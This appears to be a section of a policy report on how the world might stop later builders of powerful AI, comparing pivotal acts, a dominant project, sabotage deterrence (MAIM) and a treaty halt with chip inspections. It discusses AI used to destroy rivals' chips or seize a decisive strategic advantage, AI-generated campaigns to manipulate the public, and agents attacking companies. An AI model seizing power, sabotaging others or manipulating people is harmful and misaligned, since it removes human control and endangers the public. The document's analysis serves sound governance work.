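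| Proposal | Who acts | What happens to compute | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | The first developer of powerful AI | AI destroys other builders' chips, or blocks their use | Carries out the act |
| Dominant project | One government or coalition | The leader gathers most of it and restricts the rest | Faster research, growth and weapons |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival governments | Large data centers stay open to attack | Better spying and cyberattacks |
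| International halt | The United States and China, then others | Inspectors track chips and cap training runs | Help for inspectors, but nothing essential |

### The time available

Suppose the first powerful AI costs $10 billion to train. The cost formula gives the time until a later builder can afford to train an equally capable one.

| Combined yearly gain | Years until $100 million is enough | Years until $1 million is enough |
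|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times (efficiency triples) | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 14 times (efficiency grows tenfold) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 84 times (efficiency grows 60-fold, the estimate for followers) | 1.0 | 2.1 |

AI that speeds up research moves the world toward the lower rows of this table, but it doesn't speed up treaties or inspections as much. The United States took four years to extend its chip controls from sales to rentals, which is longer than any of the waits for the builder with $100 million. If someone steals the model or releases its parameters, there is no wait.

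### Pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" comes from discussions of AI alignment. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This deliberately strict definition excludes curing cancer, because AI developers would carry on as before and the danger would remain.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the first developer of powerful AI must use it for a task large enough to stop others from building AI that could destroy the world. If the leader merely refrains from doing anything dangerous, weaker actors will soon be able to do it instead. He guesses that five others will have the capability to destroy the world two years after the leader does. If every large developer refrains, that only buys time unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. Building a weak, safe system doesn't help either,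 because someone else will build a stronger one.

His example is "burn all GPUs", in which tiny machines would find and destroy the processors used for AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop other projects. He also thinks no weak pivotal act exists. In his view, any AI strong enough to stop all other projects could also kill everyone, so its developer must solve alignment before using it.

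Burning the chips once wouldn't be enough. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so factories made two-thirds of the year-end total that year. At the same rate, they could replace two-thirds of that total within a year of its destruction. The AI would have to keep destroying chips or stop the factories too, and its owners would begin to resemble a world government.

Arbital also lists less destructive candidates, such as copying human minds into computers. Copies of fifty researchers, running 10,000 times as fast as normal, could do a year's work in under an hour. They might solve alignment before anyone else built powerful AI, but nobody knows how to copy a mind.

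The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that even planning a pivotal act does harm. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), he argues that a company that intends to attack its competitors' hardware will frighten them into racing and taking more risks, and will have trouble finding trustworthy staff and partners. Critch accepts that humanity may need ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to control them. He would rather developers demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI.

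Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests, as an example, that many institutions could together build a more secure internet with a network of devices that disable any hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague, and that someone would still have to monitor every computer in the world and use force against countries that refused.

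Events in 2026 partly support Critch. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, without anyone destroying GPUs. But the accord that followed was voluntary, so it does not resolve Yudkowsky's doubt that persuasion can stop every developer.

### One project that outgrows its rivals

If its AI improves fast enough, a leader might be able to stop later builders without a single dramatic act. Suppose two projects are six months apart, and each progresses ten times as fast once it has automated its research. When the second project reaches that point, the first has spent six months at the higher speed and is ahead by five years of progress at the old speed. The first project could use this lead to develop weapons and industry that no rival can match, a position called a decisive strategic advantage.

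Some AI developers have had similar ideas. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei as writing that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI can help make smarter AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines a version of this idea in which the US government runs the leading project. MIRI considers this version unacceptably dangerous. The project would have to stay ahead without starting a war, prevent theft of its models, keep control of the AI, and stop its own leaders from seizing power.

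Outgrowing other builders doesn't by itself stop them. Even if the leader holds 99 percent of the world's compute, other builders can do more each year with the remaining 1 percent as methods improve. To stop them, the leader has to use its advantage to restrict what they build, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) could overcome that obstacle. Countries can keep the computers that control their missiles off every network, and a surprise attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might still undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance through much better missile defense. Nobody can test this in advance, and a leading country that was only fairly sure would be risking its own cities. The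 advantage would be more useful against companies and small groups, but governments can already stop many of them with ordinary laws.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of a dominant project could lead other countries to attack it before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this idea in a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. While a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, a country under MAIM would sabotage a rival's AI project as soon as the project seemed about to threaten the country's survival.

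The threats would escalate in steps, from cyberattacks that spoil training runs to missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which activities would provoke a response. Their clearest example is a large number of AI systems developing the next generation of AI with no people involved. They also want countries to avoid hardening their data centers so much that rivals panic. In time, agreed inspections could supplement spying and sabotage.

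Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 percent. Delaney notes that the claims also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

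Researchers disagree about how much warning rivals would have. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that fully automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that others can detect when progress reaches some level and stop it there.

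In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi doubts that governments would act even if they noticed a rival building superintelligence. He argues that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and that superintelligence is much harder to recognize than a bomb. He also questions how much a few months of delay would achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that deterrence would slow AI rather than halt it permanently. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

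Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It would give countries a few years to agree on something more stable, and a reason to allow inspections. This defense is reasonable, but it makes MAIM more a way to reach an agreement than an alternative to one.

Sabotage also doesn't work against small builders, who have no giant data center to attack. If it delayed the leaders by six months while methods and hardware kept improving 4.2-fold a year, the cost of reproducing existing models would still halve. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore pairs deterrence with strict control over who gets AI chips.

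### An international halt

MIRI prefers a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft one that the United States and China would lead and that would eventually cover nearly every country. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

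| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

People could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. A training run by the builder with $1 million would also be illegal if it used all 38 H100s without inspectors present.

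The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the inspections. It exempts specialized AI such as self-driving cars. If a country broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then take stronger action to disrupt the project. MIRI recalls that in a 2023 article Yudkowsky wanted signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The halt therefore ultimately relies on the same kind of threat as MAIM, but with agreed rules about when to use it.

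The restrictions would last until alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, which could take decades. The political will for this doesn't exist, as Scher and colleagues admit, and President Trump has rejected even a slowdown. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as governments become more worried.

The draft controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, and the technical objection to this has become stronger since it was written. Scher and colleagues say that governments would need more invasive controls once AI could do much of AI research itself, because existing models could then find ways around the limits on hardware. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Governments that began a halt now might therefore have to monitor what existing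 models do as well as how developers train new ones.

### How inspectors could check the limits

AI chips are easier to monitor than software, but no single method would be enough.

| Method | What it can show | State at the end of 2026 | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Partial sales and customs records | Matching records to find missing chips |
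| Satellite images and power data | Large data centers, including undeclared ones | Private researchers already use satellite images | Searching more images, more often |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and what they run | No international system for AI chips | Reading code and logs |
| Reporting built into chips | Location, or the type of work | Congress was considering a tracking requirement | Finding flaws before cheaters do |

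A chip register would start with a large gap. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations within two months, so the difference between those two figures is enough for about 1,300 clusters that could each break the draft's upper limit. Recording new chips wouldn't close this gap, so governments would have to find old ones through purchase records, informants and surprise inspections.

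Satellites and power meters work best for finding large sites. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 1,000 H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, far less than the 50-megawatt data centers that New York paused. Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts and fit inside an ordinary building.

Inspectors could monitor chips through remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message about the software it is running. Scher and colleagues consider this technology too immature to rely on. An owner could refuse a software update, or tamper with a chip whose location inspectors did not know. They therefore propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access at first and replacing some visits with tamper-resistant reporting later.

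Hendrycks and Khoja also mention AI-assisted inspections. For example, an AI inspector might read a company's confidential code and report only whether the company broke a rule. Both sides would have to trust that the inspector had no hidden instructions. Better AI could also help cheaters, for example by connecting many small sites into one training run.

### Why the limit would have to keep falling

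The draft's numbers are consistent for now. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at typical training speeds, or about two years with faster, less precise arithmetic, so a small hidden cluster would take years to do a banned run. But efficiency gains would weaken this limit, as they would any cap on compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, keeping the risk constant would mean shrinking the permitted cluster from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and less than one after three.

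The limit would soon apply to home computers. A home computer with a tenth of the power of an H100 could match the largest cluster permitted today after 4.6 years if efficiency tripled each year, or after 2.2 years if it rose tenfold each year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computer, and think it would be wrong to try. A sudden discovery could be worse, because governments would have no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

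This is why they want to restrict research, even though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so interviews and rewards for whistleblowers could uncover much of the cheating. This looked more plausible before AI also did research. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 AI agents working at a time in August 2026, and it isn't obvious how a whistleblower program could use them.

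A cap on compute might itself slow efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past gains to methods that work best in large runs, and nobody could test such methods at full scale under the treaty. The cap would still have to fall, but perhaps more slowly than threefold a year.

### Changing people's minds

A gentler way to stop later builders is to make fewer people want to build. Powerful AI might be able to convince many voters, investors and engineers that building more of it is a mistake. In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Critch mentions a more hostile version, in which AI generates mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means.

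Even a very persuasive AI might not get a company to give up its main product. Persuasion also becomes a weaker safeguard as powerful AI gets cheaper to build. If persuasion stops 99 percent of the groups that can afford to build it, probably none of 10 such groups would go ahead, but about 100 of 10,000 would. Yudkowsky mocks a similar idea, using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter, because it wouldn't stop even one determined laboratory.

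Persuasion is more likely to work while only a few organizations can build powerful AI, since their boards, investors and governments can all say no. But developers could use the same AI to win support for their next data center. Using AI to manipulate the public would be wrong even for a good cause, and people who found out might trust warnings about AI less.

### Shared benefits and better defenses

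People have less reason to build powerful AI if they can already use it. Scher and colleagues would offer countries that join the treaty access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a shared system could cure diseases and run factories for everyone, a country would gain little by spending billions to build its own.

This would satisfy people who want what AI can do for them, but not a government that feared losing access or someone who wanted AI to do things the shared system refused. Those who cared most about having their own AI would keep building it, and some of them might be the most dangerous builders.

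Another approach is to assume that others will build powerful AI and try to make that less harmful. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many others the "critical period". During this period, the leader can use its stronger model to fix security holes. If AI research speeds up, the period gets shorter, but the repairs might also take less time.

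Suppose software companies could fix most of the holes in a year, but hospitals and power companies took three years to install the updates. With the 3.2-year wait from the earlier table, the hospitals and power companies would finish just in time. With the 1.7-year wait, they would be exposed for more than a year. AI could help write the updates, but installing them can require shutting down a power plant, which AI can't easily do.

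Biological weapons are harder to defend against because a virus can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine. Scher and colleagues think AI will almost certainly help create at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. They don't prove this, but an attacker needs only one that defenses can't stop. Better defenses would still reduce the harm from many attacks and give any treaty more room for error, and they don't require rivals to trust each other.

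### War and catastrophe

The compute trend could also stop without anyone choosing to stop it. A war over Taiwan could close the factories that make most advanced AI chips. Delaney mentions that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage power grids and electronics badly enough to set AI back years. Some of the proposals could cause such a war if a threat of sabotage failed.

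As with burning GPUs, the interruption would last only if the factories were lost too. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone. But scientists would still remember how to build AI. If they somehow kept tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 59,000-fold in ten years, and old chips that survived might be enough.

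War could also make governments more eager to build AI and better at hiding it. A disaster caused by AI might make them less eager. OpenAI paused after agents attacked one company. MIRI says the political will for a halt is missing, and a catastrophe that killed many people could create it. But such a catastrophe might leave no survivors, and if it did leave some, they might not agree about its cause.

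### Who would hold the power

Every plan that can stop all later builders gives someone the power to decide who may build. With a pivotal act, the staff of one company could hold that power. In a dominant project, one government would hold it, and under the draft treaty, a council that begins with the United States and China would. Those in charge could use chip inspections against political opponents, or keep the restrictions after the danger had passed.

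Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is greater without a treaty. They argue that a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and that between one and ten people might control it. They would limit the treaty's power through narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries. MIRI rates the risk of lasting bad government as medium under a halt and high under a US national project, although these ratings come from people who already favor a halt.

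Their comparison depends on whether the first company to build superintelligence could use it to stop everyone else from building their own. If it could, a treaty that prevented superintelligence would also prevent an extreme concentration of power. If it couldn't, falling costs would eventually spread the technology, and a treaty would leave power in fewer hands than having no treaty. But without a treaty, many people would then be able to build something that could kill everyone, so wider access would not necessarily make anyone freer.
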